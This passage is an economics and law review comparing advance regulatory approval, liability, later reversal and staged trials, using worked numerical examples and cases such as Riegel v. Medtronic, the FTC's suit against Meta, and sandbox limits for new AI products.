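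Logue accepts the principle but points out that dangerous firms have a reason to pose as safe ones. If many succeed, three prices could be worse than one. He also notes that insurers already sort their customers by risk, and that competition gives them a reason to do it accurately. Galle suggests that courts waste money by measuring each harm precisely, but Logue replies that the measurement also determines how much the victim should receive. Grouping therefore answers much of the objection to uniformity where an agency can check the facts that determine a firm's group, such as the size of a tank and its distance from the nearest well. An agency can't easily check how careful a firm's workers are.

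### Capture, innovation and outdated rules

Regulators can also come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation to increase their own profits. A permit requirement suits that purpose, as Milton suspected of the booksellers. A captured reviewer can approve an insider's dangerous project and refuse a rival's safe one.

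Glaeser and Shleifer reply that Stigler's account does not fit the period they study, when both industry and corrupt politicians vehemently opposed the new regulation. They accept that capture became important later in the twentieth century, and that the risk of it is sometimes a reason for doing nothing. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in *Public Choice*, objects that people can subvert both courts and regulators, so neither is better in general. It argues that it matters more whether an institution is centralised and whether others can contest its decisions. This seems right and is compatible with Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which the cost of subversion varies between countries and between activities. It suggests that a permit system is safer from capture if neighbours and competitors can challenge a decision than if one official decides alone.

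Supporters also argue that approval can encourage innovation by making liability more predictable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make errors, and that the risk of an unpredictable verdict can keep firms from entering a market or trying something new. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the firm, it can be worth assessing the firm's risk in advance and setting a standard to match. A firm that complies would then face reduced damages or none. The chemical firm might prefer a demanding permit to years of uncertainty about how a jury would judge its valves. But this holds only if the permit gives real protection from lawsuits and arrives soon enough to be useful.

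Keeping requirements up to date is harder. Logue observes that a regulator who prescribes a technology needs to know the costs and benefits of every alternative, including producing less. Even if the regulator chooses well, a better leak sensor may come out a year later, and a firm that already has its permit has no reason under regulation alone to buy one. The regulator could instead set a maximum leak rate and leave the method to the firm, but checking a valve in advance is much easier than predicting how much a tank will leak.

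Another option is to require only precautions that make sense for nearly every firm. Logue's examples include safe wiring and enough exits in workplaces, seatbelts in new cars, and licences for structural engineers. An agency can set such a minimum without knowing much about any particular firm and will rarely need to revise it. But the minimum will be too low for the most dangerous firms, and approval alone gives them no reason to exceed it.

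## The case for using approval and liability together

The threat of damages can give the most dangerous firms a reason to do more than a low minimum standard requires. Supporters of joint use would therefore make the chemical firm meet a standard before it fills its tank and also make it pay if the tank leaks. Many activities already face both controls. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives the example of American drug companies, which must run tests before the FDA will license a drug and can still face suits from patients afterward. A cement plant must be on a site that zoning rules allow, and the hospital next door can still sue over noise and dust. Some bills on AI models also pair a duty of care with a power to block a release.

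### How a standard and liability share the work

Under joint use, a firm's level of care must be at least s, and the firm takes more care if the threat of damages makes that worthwhile. Its level of care is therefore the larger of s and the level it would choose under liability alone. Three of Shavell's propositions deal with when joint use is better than either control alone.

Proposition 3 treats approval and liability as alternatives. Approval is better if q or y is low enough, or if firms are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability is better.

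Proposition 4 concerns the best standard when approval and liability both apply. With approval alone, lowering the standard below s\* would reduce every firm's care, including that of the most dangerous firms. With liability in place, the dangerous firms may take more care than the standard requires. A lower standard then affects only the firms that pose little risk, many of which were spending too much on care, so the regulator should set it below s\*. If q or y is so low that liability adds almost nothing, the standard should stay at s\*.

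According to Proposition 5, liability alone is best when victims always sue and firms can pay in full. Approval alone is best when the chance of a suit (q) or the firm's assets (y) are very low. In between, it is best to combine liability with a standard below s\*.

The following example is an illustration, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Let p(x) = 1/(1+x). Half the firms would cause harm of 4 and half would cause harm of 36, and all of them have enough assets to pay. A firm that expects to pay D after an accident minimises x + D/(1+x), so it chooses

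x = √D − 1

Care is first-best when D equals h. Low-harm firms should then spend 1, for a total cost of 1 + 4/2 = 3, and high-harm firms should spend 5, for a total cost of 5 + 36/6 = 11. The average total cost is 7.00.

With approval alone, the regulator bases the standard on the average harm of 20, so s\* = √20 − 1, or about 3.47. The average cost is 3.47 + 20/4.47, or 7.94.

With liability alone, D equals qh. If q is 0.64, low-harm firms spend √2.56 − 1 = 0.6 on care and high-harm firms spend √23.04 − 1 = 3.8. Their total costs are 3.1 and 11.3, an average of 7.20. Adding a standard of 1 raises low-harm firms' care to the first-best level and leaves high-harm firms at 3.8. Low-harm firms' total cost falls to 3, and the average falls to 7.15. Keeping the standard at 3.47 would raise the average to 7.83, because low-harm firms would spend far too much on care.

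| Chance of suit, q | Care under liability (low-harm, high-harm) | Liability alone | Liability plus a standard of 1 | Approval alone | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.94 | Liability alone |
| 0.64 | 0.6, 3.8 | 7.20 | 7.15 | 7.94 | Both |
| 0.25 | 0, 2 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 7.94 | Approval alone |

When q is 1, the standard has no effect, so there is no reason to pay for enforcing it. When q is 0.25, high-harm firms spend only 2 under liability, and a standard of 1 doesn't change that. The regulator does better by raising the standard to 3.47, and then liability has no effect. Using both is best for any q between about 0.33 and 1. At some of these values, such as 0.35, approval alone beats liability alone, but abolishing liability would still be a mistake.

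In this example the best joint standard is exactly the first-best care of the low-harm firms. In Shavell's model, where harm varies continuously, it is slightly higher, because a small increase costs the safest firms almost nothing and improves the care of firms just above them. His own numerical example gives these joint standards:

| Assets and chance of suit | Best joint standard | Firms that the standard affects |
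|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | All |

Adding the standard to liability gains only about a tenth of a cent per firm in the top row and 13 cents in the middle row. Shavell acknowledges that his model leaves out administrative costs. If checking each firm's compliance cost even a dollar, liability alone would be better in both cases. The case for using both is therefore much weaker where liability already works fairly well than the proposition on its own suggests.

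Using approval and liability together can matter more when the regulator knows something that firms don't. In the version of the model where only the regulator sees one part of the harm, h₂, firms expect h₂ to be $10,000 on average. The best joint standard is $70 if h₂ is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If h₂ is zero, the best standard is zero, because firms overestimate the danger and already take more than enough care.

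### When firms cannot predict the court

Shavell's argument for joint use depends on weak liability, with firms that can't pay or victims who don't sue. Kolstad and colleagues offer a different reason, which applies even if every victim sues a solvent firm. Under negligence, a firm has to choose its care before it knows how much a court will require. Let R(x) be the chance that a court will find care of x inadequate. The firm minimises x + R(x)p(x)h, and it adds care until

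1 = −R(x)p′(x)h − R′(x)p(x)h

The first term on the right is what the firm saves because accidents become less likely. It is smaller than the saving to society, −p′(x)h, because the firm expects to win some cases, and this leads it to take too little care. The second term is what the firm saves because it becomes less likely to lose in court, and this pushes it to take more care.

Either effect can be larger, even when courts require the first-best level of care on average. In the illustration above, that level is 5 for a high-harm firm. If courts are equally likely to require 4 or 6, the firm will spend 6 to be sure of never paying damages. If they are equally likely to require 2 or 8, being sure costs too much, so the firm will spend about 3.2 and accept an even chance of losing.

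Kolstad and colleagues conclude that firms take too little care when they are very uncertain what standard a court will apply, as when a technology is new (genetic engineering was at the time), and too much when they are only slightly uncertain. In their model, adding a regulatory standard always raises care, because the firm assumes that no court will require less than the regulator does. A standard therefore helps in a new industry with no settled precedents but makes matters worse where firms are already too cautious. When it helps, it should normally be set below the socially optimal level of care, since the risk of liability will lead the firm to exceed it.

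*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz 1998), a comment on the 1990 journal version, identified and filled a gap in the proof. Kolstad and colleagues calculated a firm's expected damages by multiplying the chance of being found careless by the average expected harm. But a court may demand more care when the evidence shows that the danger was greater. The harm in the cases a firm loses would then be above average, and the formula would understate the firm's expected damages. Ewerhart and Schmitz restored the formula by also assuming that courts award the harm that was expected beforehand, whatever the actual harm, and that the chance of an accident does not depend on the facts that determine the court's view. They call these assumptions mild, but the first seems less so in practice, since courts usually try to compensate the victim's actual loss.

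### Rich firms and poor firms

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raises a more basic objection. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, all firms are alike and the regulator could require first-best care, so liability is unnecessary. In Shavell's model, joint use helps only because courts consistently award only h even though some injurers escape suit. Damages of h/q would correct this error. In the illustration with q at 0.64, damages of 6.25 and 56.25 would lower the average cost to 7.00 without any standard.

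Schmitz proves that if courts award damages of h/q and all firms have the same assets, using both controls is never better than using the better one alone. If firms can afford these damages, liability already leads them to take first-best care, so adding a standard either has no effect or makes them take too much. If they can't, liability leads them to take only as much care as their assets support, and it has no effect when the standard requires more than that.

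Joint use can still be best when some firms are richer than others. Suppose q is 1 and half the firms of each type in the illustration have no assets, while the rest can pay in full. With liability alone, the firms without assets take no care and the average cost is 13.50. With approval alone, the average cost is still 7.94. The best combination adds a standard of about 2.83 to liability and lowers the average cost to 7.74. Firms without assets take the required care, while rich high-harm firms spend 5 because they would have to pay for an accident. The standard is below 3.47 because it also forces rich low-harm firms to spend too much.

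This is a better reason to use both controls than persistent mistakes by courts, since firms in most industries differ in wealth. But Shavell's assumption about damages is plausible. Courts commonly award damages equal to harm, and multiplying them by 1/q would require an estimate of how many injurers escape liability. Schmitz notes that the result depends on holding everyone to the same standard. If the regulator could set a standard for poor firms only and leave rich firms to liability, no firm would need both controls. He suggests that such a rule might be unacceptable because it treats people unequally.

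Liability can also be too weak when money can't make up for the injury. In *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) study accidents, such as those causing death or serious injury, in which damages compensate victims only partly and potential victims can change their exposure to the risk. They find that a regulatory standard can allow courts to set a higher and more efficient standard of negligence.

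A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that an accident does harm of 36 but a court can award only 4. A firm that ignores the court's negligence standard would spend 1 on care and expect to pay 2 in damages, for a total of 3, so it will not obey a standard that costs more than 3. If a regulator requires the firm to spend 4 on care, ignoring the court's standard would cost it that 4 plus 0.8 in expected damages, for a total of 4.8. The firm will then obey a negligence standard as high as 4.8, close to the first-best level of 5.

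D'Antoni and Tabbach conclude that the regulatory standard should be lower than the negligence standard. This matches two common legal doctrines. A firm that breaks a safety regulation is often automatically negligent, but a firm that obeys it may still be found negligent.

### Should approval excuse a firm from liability?

A compliance defence is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it obeys the regulator. It makes a low standard dangerous. In the illustration with q at 0.64, the best joint arrangement has a standard of 1 and costs 7.15 on average. If meeting that standard excused firms from liability, high-harm firms would cut their care from 3.8 to 1. Each would then cost society 1 + 36/2 = 19, and the average would rise to 11.00. A regulator that expected this would raise the standard to 3.47, which lowers the average to 7.94 but gives up all the benefit of liability.

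Shavell observed in 1983 that complying with regulations did not generally give immunity from liability and that people regarded regulatory requirements as minimal. This matches the best policy in his model. The main argument for letting compliance limit liability is that courts make mistakes, which can deter useful activity. In an example from Schwartzstein and Shleifer, a company could build a nuclear plant at a site with little earthquake risk, where extra safeguards aren't worth their cost. It may decide not to build because it fears that, after an accident, a court would wrongly decide that the plant needed them. A regulator could classify the site as safe in advance and protect the company from some or all of the damages.

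This argument holds only if the activity has benefits that the firm can't charge for and regulators are good enough at telling safe firms from unsafe ones. If the firm receives the whole benefit, strict liability with damages equal to harm already leads to first-best care and activity in the model, and regulation adds nothing. Regulators don't have to be better than courts at identifying unsafe firms if courts still hear the cases, because the regulator's classification adds to what the court finds out. Replacing courts with regulators who make the same errors, however, brings no gain.

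Even when both conditions hold, full immunity is right only if the activity would be worth having without the precaution. Suppose a vaccine prevents $1 million of illness, and leaving out a warning would cause $200,000 of expected harm. Society is better off with the vaccine even if the company carelessly omits the warning, so a company that meets the regulator's requirements should be immune from suits. Now suppose an airline's flights are worth $1 million but would cause $3 million of expected harm if the airline neglected maintenance. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, a compliant firm should then face lower damages, but not be immune.

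Some damages are worth keeping because regulators will classify some unsafe firms as safe. These firms have more accidents than safe ones, and courts are more likely to find them at fault, so modest damages will keep some of them out of the market without deterring safe firms. But damages this low give the unsafe firms that do enter no reason to take the precaution they lack. Reducing liability therefore means that some firms won't take care when they would have under a full negligence rule, and the size of this loss depends on how often the regulator is wrong.

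Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that full immunity should be rare, and their model's assumptions give further reasons for caution about granting it. The model assumes that firms can pay any damages and that every accident leads to a suit, so its firms have more to fear from courts than many real firms do. It also assumes that the state can't subsidise the activity. Where the state can, paying a vaccine maker directly might encourage production without removing the maker's reason to be careful.

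### Devices, drugs and pesticides

In the United States, the question is often whether federal law overrides state law, which is called pre-emption. Most suits over product injuries rely on state law, so a federal approval that pre-empts them works like a compliance defence.

The Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996. His doctor had used it despite a label advising against use in arteries like his, and had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its limit of eight. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, arguing that the catheter's design, label and manufacture were defective. The FDA had approved the catheter, and a 1976 federal statute prohibits states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that the state-law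 duties the Riegels relied on were such requirements, so the suit could not proceed.

Justice Scalia's majority opinion also gave an economic reason. The FDA weighs the lives a device will save against the injuries it will cause, but a jury sees only the injured patient, and "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". This resembles Schwartzstein and Shleifer's concern about activities whose benefits go to other people. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women. She thought Congress was unlikely to have meant to leave people without compensation. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even thorough review can miss problems and that liability provides a separate layer of protection.

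The scope of the decision depends on how thoroughly the FDA has reviewed a device. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. Most new devices instead enter the market through a quicker clearance, because they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device. In 1996, the Court held that this clearance did not bar the negligence and strict liability claims in the case before it. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32. It makes sense to give more protection from liability after a closer review, because the regulator is then less likely to have mistaken an unsafe product for a safe one. But the devices that get full approval also tend to be the ones that can do the most harm.

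A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court decided that FDA approval of a drug does not pre-empt suits over it, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer note. The drug statute has no clause like the one for devices. Drug makers could also strengthen a warning first and seek the FDA's approval afterward, so a suit could push them to do something the law allowed. But the maker of an approved device needs permission for any change to its design or label that affects safety. Liability can't lead a firm to exceed a standard if the law forbids it to do so, although the prospect of damages could still lead it to ask for permission sooner.

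The different outcomes depended more on the wording of the statutes than on the economic test, which doesn't explain them. Some drugs are as valuable to society as any device, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer's examples of products that might deserve immunity are vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved labels for weedkillers containing glyphosate without requiring a cancer warning. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that users could not sue under state law over the missing warning. It stressed that a manufacturer must use the approved label until the EPA approves or requires a new one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by statutes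 with similar clauses. Another firm, Bergeson & Campbell, notes that suits over a product's design, faulty manufacture or fraud may still be possible.

The Supreme Court also said in *Riegel* that pre-emption doesn't stop states from allowing damages when a manufacturer has violated FDA regulations. If a device complies with every rule but turns out to be dangerous, patients must rely on the FDA's review after approval. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and the agency can withdraw its approval, which can protect future patients but doesn't compensate those already injured. Henry and colleagues include such withdrawal in the model they use to study when pre-emption makes sense.

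## The case for acting first and reviewing afterward

An agency that can withdraw its approval later has less reason to insist on certainty at the start. Supporters of acting first argue that certainty is often unavailable anyway, because some facts emerge only when people act. Suppose a new drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including a case. If doctors then prescribe the drug to a million people, the pattern will be hard to miss, but about a hundred people will have had the reaction.

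The argument therefore depends on how much harm the activity does while people are still learning its effects, and on whether anyone can stop it once they find it is harmful.

### When it pays to act in order to learn

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, modeled this argument in two periods. A firm wants to start an activity whose first-period effect on society, including the firm's own profit, is θ. This effect may be positive or negative, and nobody knows it in advance. If the regulator blocks the activity, the value to society is zero. If the regulator allows it and the firm goes ahead, everyone learns θ during the first period. The regulator then either lets the activity continue or orders the firm to undo it, at a cost of k. If it continues, it has a further effect of nθ, where n is the weight of the second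 period relative to the first.

Once the regulator knows θ, it should undo the activity if

−nθ > k

that is, if the harm still to come is greater than the cost of undoing. The harm from the first period doesn't enter the comparison because no decision can change it. A mildly harmful activity will therefore stay in place if it is expensive to undo, even though the regulator would have blocked it had it known the truth at the start.

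The expected value of allowing the activity is

W = E(θ) + n·Pr(θ ≥ −k/n)·E(θ | θ ≥ −k/n) − k·Pr(θ < −k/n)

The first term is the average effect in the first period, when nobody can yet tell good activities from bad ones. The second is the later effect when the regulator lets the activity continue, and the third is the cost of undoing the activity when the regulator stops it.

According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren's Proposition 1, when the firm wants to go ahead, the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if its expected effect is negative and k is above a threshold.

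For example, suppose the effect is +10 or −14 with equal chance, and the second period counts three times as much as the first. The expected effect is −2, so a regulator that had to decide once and for all would refuse. But if the regulator can undo the activity, allowing it costs 2 on average in the first period and then brings a gain of 30 half the time. The other half of the time, the regulator pays k to avoid a further loss of 42. Acting first is therefore worth

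−2 + 15 − 0.5k = 13 − 0.5k

as long as k is below 42, so that undoing still pays. This is positive when k is below 26. If k is between 26 and 42, the regulator would undo a bad activity but should not have allowed it. Above 42 it would never undo anything, and acting first is worth −8.

Now suppose the bad outcome is −40 instead of −14. The expected first-period loss rises to 15, which cancels the expected gain from continuing in the good case. Acting first is then worth −0.5k, so blocking is better at every positive k. The regulator can still avoid all the later harm by undoing the action, but this does not repair the harm from the first period.

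| Cost of undoing, k | Value of acting first if the bad outcome is −14 | Value of acting first if the bad outcome is −40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | −5 |
| 26 | 0 | −13 |
| 40 | −7 | −20 |
| 60 | −8 (the regulator leaves it in place) | −30 |

The threshold also depends on how soon the regulator learns the effects. If learning takes so long that the second period counts only as much as the first, the threshold in the original example falls from 26 to 6. If the second period counts five times as much, it rises to 46. Greater uncertainty also raises the threshold if the average stays the same. With outcomes of +20 and −24, the expected effect is still −2, but the threshold is 56, because the regulator keeps the larger gain and cuts short the larger loss. Unknown effects therefore don't automatically justify refusing a new technology, but they do if the bad outcome is so severe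 that it dominates the average, or if nobody can reverse it.

### How firms respond to the threat of reversal

The example so far assumes that the firm will go ahead. But the prospect of a later order to undo everything may keep it from starting, which is called the chilling effect. This can happen when an activity is most profitable for the firm in the cases where it is worst for society. For example, when two close competitors merge, they make large profits if the merger gives them a lot of power over prices, but customers receive most of the savings if it gives them little.

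Suppose such a merger is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 per period to society, and the second period again counts three times. The companies earn 1 per period in the good case and 5 in the bad one, and undoing the merger would cost them 12. If nobody reviews the merger later, the companies expect to earn 12 in total, and society expects to gain 8. If the regulator will undo a bad merger, the companies expect 3 from the first period and 1.5 from continuing in the good case, minus an expected 6 for having to undo the merger. They would lose 1.5 on average, so they don't merge, and society misses the expected gain of 8.

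The regulator would do better here to promise never to reopen the case. It would do even better to promise the companies a payment of 3 if it breaks them up. They would then just break even, and society would gain 11, because the regulator could still undo a bad merger. If compensation is impossible, Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that under certain conditions the regulator should commit to undoing only the worst mergers. They doubt this would work in practice, since outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reopened a case but not which standard it applied.

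The chilling effect may be stronger in competition law than in this example. In the model, a company's losses count as much as everyone else's, but competition authorities in most countries consider only consumers. An authority that ignores the company's losses will order more reversals, and companies will fear them more.

The threat of reversal can also improve behaviour. Suppose only the merged company learns how large its savings are, but the regulator can see its prices. A company with large savings can charge a low price and still make money, so a low price is evidence that the merger was worthwhile. Companies with moderate savings will cut their prices to pass the regulator's test, which benefits customers. Those with very small savings would give up too much profit by doing so, and will charge their most profitable price until the regulator breaks them up.

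This works only if a company gains more from keeping a good merger than from keeping a bad one. If the worst mergers are the most profitable, the companies behind them also have the most reason to make a good impression by holding their prices down before the review. In the model, companies also stop holding their prices down once they pass, because they no longer have a reason to. Regular reviews might keep prices down for longer, but they would also prolong the uncertainty that discourages companies from merging.

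Firms may also deliberately make an activity harder to undo. In the earlier example with an effect of +10 or −14, if k is 20 and the firm earns 5 per period in either case, the firm expects a profit of 2.5 and society expects to gain 3. But after getting permission, the firm could entangle the activity with the rest of its business so that undoing it would cost 45. The regulator would then leave the activity in place even if it were harmful, since undoing it would avoid a loss of only 42. The firm's expected profit would rise to 20, while society's expected gain of 3 would become an expected loss of 8.

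A regulator that expects the firm to make the activity hard to undo should refuse permission. The firm then earns nothing, so it would be better off if it could commit to keeping the activity easy to undo. This suggests that a regulator could make such a commitment a condition of approval, for example by requiring two merging businesses to keep their computer systems separate for the first few years. Ottaviani and Wickelgren caution that a regulator might not be able to specify in advance how easy the activity should be to undo.

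All these responses make reversals rarer, because firms don't start, behave better or make reversal too expensive. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of whether later review is working.

### Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp

Ottaviani and Wickelgren's main example is Facebook, now called Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, let it buy the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The European Commission also approved the $19 billion WhatsApp purchase. It relied partly on predictions, including one that Facebook would find it hard to match its users' accounts with WhatsApp's. That prediction was wrong, and the Commission later fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information. The fine suggests that Facebook could have corrected this mistake beforehand, but nobody could have known in 2012 how large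 Instagram would become.

In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, claiming that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. The agency cited a 2008 email in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Ottaviani and Wickelgren presented the suit as a clear case of later review correcting an earlier error. They also suggested that a simultaneous outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021 was a sign that the company was integrating them, which would make a breakup more expensive. But shared systems also save money, so the outage can't show why the company integrated them.

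On November 18, 2025, after nearly five years of litigation, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta held an unlawful monopoly, according to Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025). He found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, as Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) explains. The FTC appealed in January 2026, arguing that Meta had kept its monopoly for over a decade by buying the rivals it feared. In October it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

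Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reports one of the FTC's arguments on appeal, that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial. If the appeals court disagrees, a company can benefit from slow review, because new competitors may appear before the trial. But accepting the argument might require a judge to break up a company that is no longer dominant.

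In the two-period model, everyone learns the activity's effect at the end of the first period. But thirteen years after Facebook bought Instagram, the parties still disagreed about the effect of the purchase. They could observe what Instagram became under Facebook's ownership, but not what it would have become alone. This problem is much smaller for a drug, because doctors can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. People learn less from acting first when there is only one case and nothing to compare it with.

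Supporters of Meta also see a chilling effect. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls the suit "regulator's remorse" over a purchase the agency had let through. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also asked the appeals court to leave the ruling in place, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. But fear of later suits has not obviously kept large technology companies from buying others. Ottaviani and Wickelgren quote the head of the British competition authority, who said in 2019 that the five largest had made over 400 acquisitions in a decade, and that authorities had examined only a handful of them and blocked none.

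Undoing a merger may also cost less than companies claim. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite a survey by Kwoka and Valletti of past breakups that eventually led to lower prices and more innovation.

### Withdrawal, approval and liability compared

Unlike the two-period model, the model by Henry and colleagues includes a testing stage. The best policy in that model depends on three levels of confidence that a product is good. The firm should abandon testing if confidence falls very low, introduce the product if confidence rises high enough, and withdraw it if confidence later drops to a level in between. A product can therefore be worth testing further but too doubtful to keep selling, because a bad product harms the public only while it is on sale.

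Left alone, the firm in this model would start selling at once and never stop, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, a bad one costs society 20 a year, and the firm earns 4 a year either way. If the firm must pay damages of 24 a year for a bad product, it ends up with −20, the whole loss to society. But it still receives only 4 of the 10 from a good one, so it is too cautious. It gives up testing too early, introduces the product too late and withdraws it too soon.

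With damages of 12, the firm receives 4 or −8, which is 40 percent of society's gain or loss, so it withdraws the product at the right time. But it pays the whole cost of testing and gets only 40 percent of the benefit, so it tests too little. No single level of damages can correct both decisions. Henry and colleagues prove that whenever a good product benefits people other than the firm, the best level of damages is below full compensation for the harm.

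A regulator with the power to order withdrawal can remove the product at the same point without charging damages. The firm keeps what it earned before withdrawal, even if the product was bad, which gives it more reason to test. If the regulator also controls approval, testing is the only decision left to the firm.

Whether liability is still useful then depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to other people. If the firm captures most of the benefit, it tests too much. It will keep testing a weak product, hoping for results good enough for approval, since it would profit from selling the product even if it were harmful. Liability makes this less attractive. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm tests too little, and liability makes the problem worse. Henry and colleagues conclude that in this case approval should pre-empt liability. The regulator should also be somewhat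 more lenient about approval and withdrawal than if it controlled the testing itself.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for limiting liability depends on courts wrongly punishing safe firms, but Henry and colleagues recommend pre-emption even if the firm pays damages only for products that really are bad.

Henry and colleagues think that actual regulation roughly follows this pattern. Most ordinary products have few benefits for outsiders, and liability is the main control on them. Drugs have large benefits for outsiders and face strict approval. For COVID-19 vaccines, where the benefit to others was exceptionally large, governments hurried approval and protected manufacturers from suits. American law fits the pattern only loosely, however. Patients can still sue over approved drugs but often can't sue over approved devices, and it is hard to see why devices would benefit outsiders more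 than drugs do.

They give aircraft as an example of an intermediate case, in which lenient approval is backed by the threat of large damages. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, and the model stayed in service until another crashed in Ethiopia the following year. One case can't show whether lenient approval is a good policy in general, but the policy relies on somebody withdrawing a product when it proves dangerous, and that didn't happen after the first crash.

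### Starting on a small scale

Staged release reduces the harm done while people are learning. The chemical firm could fill its tank to a tenth of capacity, test the neighbours' wells for six months, and fill the rest only if the water stays clean.

The benefit can be large. When the outcomes were +10 and −40, blocking was better than acting first at any positive k. Now suppose the firm begins at a tenth of full scale, that this reveals just as much, and that undoing the small version costs a tenth as much. The expected loss in the first period falls from 15 to 1.5. If the news is good, the firm expands and society gains 30. If it is bad, the worst that can happen is that the small version stays in place and does further harm of 12. The trial is therefore worth at least

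−1.5 + 15 − 6 = 7.5

however costly undoing is. An activity that nobody should start at full scale can be well worth starting at a tenth of it.

A regulatory sandbox applies this idea to new products. The regulator lets a firm test a product on a limited number of users under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The British financial regulator introduced one in 2015. More than 50 regulators have since done the same, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving cars, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

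A small trial reveals less than a full release. A trial with a few hundred users can show that a payment app confuses people, but not what happens to banks when half the country moves its savings through the app on the same afternoon. Close supervision can also hide problems, because users and firms may behave differently while the regulator is watching. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that approving an activity under conditions that prevent anyone from learning much is similar to blocking it.

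### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

A developer might run a trial voluntarily if it had to pay for any harm. Guerreiro and colleagues use a model of a new AI product to examine whether this liability would be enough, and find that it depends on whether the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

If the regulator and the developer agree on how likely harm is, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs leads the developer to choose the right trial and the right release. Like strict liability, the tax makes the developer pay for the harm to everyone else. But suppose the regulator thinks a product has a 20 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, while the developer sincerely thinks the chance is 2 percent. The product would earn $10 million. The regulator expects $20 million of harm and wants to stop the release, but the developer expects to pay $2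 million in tax, so it goes ahead. The tax fails even though the developer is honest and can pay in full, because the developer acts on its own estimate of how likely the harm is.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance based on its own estimate. This can settle the final decision about release, since the regulator can set the tax at zero for a good product and take all the revenue from a bad one. It doesn't work for the size of the trial. Let N be the number of households and κ the number of users needed to be certain of learning something. A trial with fewer users, μ, succeeds with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Whoever chooses the trial will want

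μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ compares the expected value of the information with the net cost of exposing one more user now. An optimistic developer has a higher Λ than the regulator, because it thinks exposure does little harm and expects the results to lead to a profitable release.

Suppose there are a million households, κ is 100,000 and α is one-half. A regulator with a Λ of 0.1 wants a trial with 25,000 users, which has a 50 percent chance of producing information. A developer with a Λ of 0.15 wants 56,250 users. The right tax would close this gap, but it depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator can't see. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because that lowers its tax. If the regulator sets one tax for all developers, the most optimistic will still expose too many users and the least optimistic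 will test on too few.

A limit of 25,000 users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model would like to test on at least that many, so they all test on exactly 25,000, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Afterward, the regulator looks at the results and either permits full release or orders withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves the best possible outcome as the regulator sees it. They acknowledge that a tax can do the same if it confiscates the developer's revenue for exceeding the limit, but such a tax is effectively a limit.

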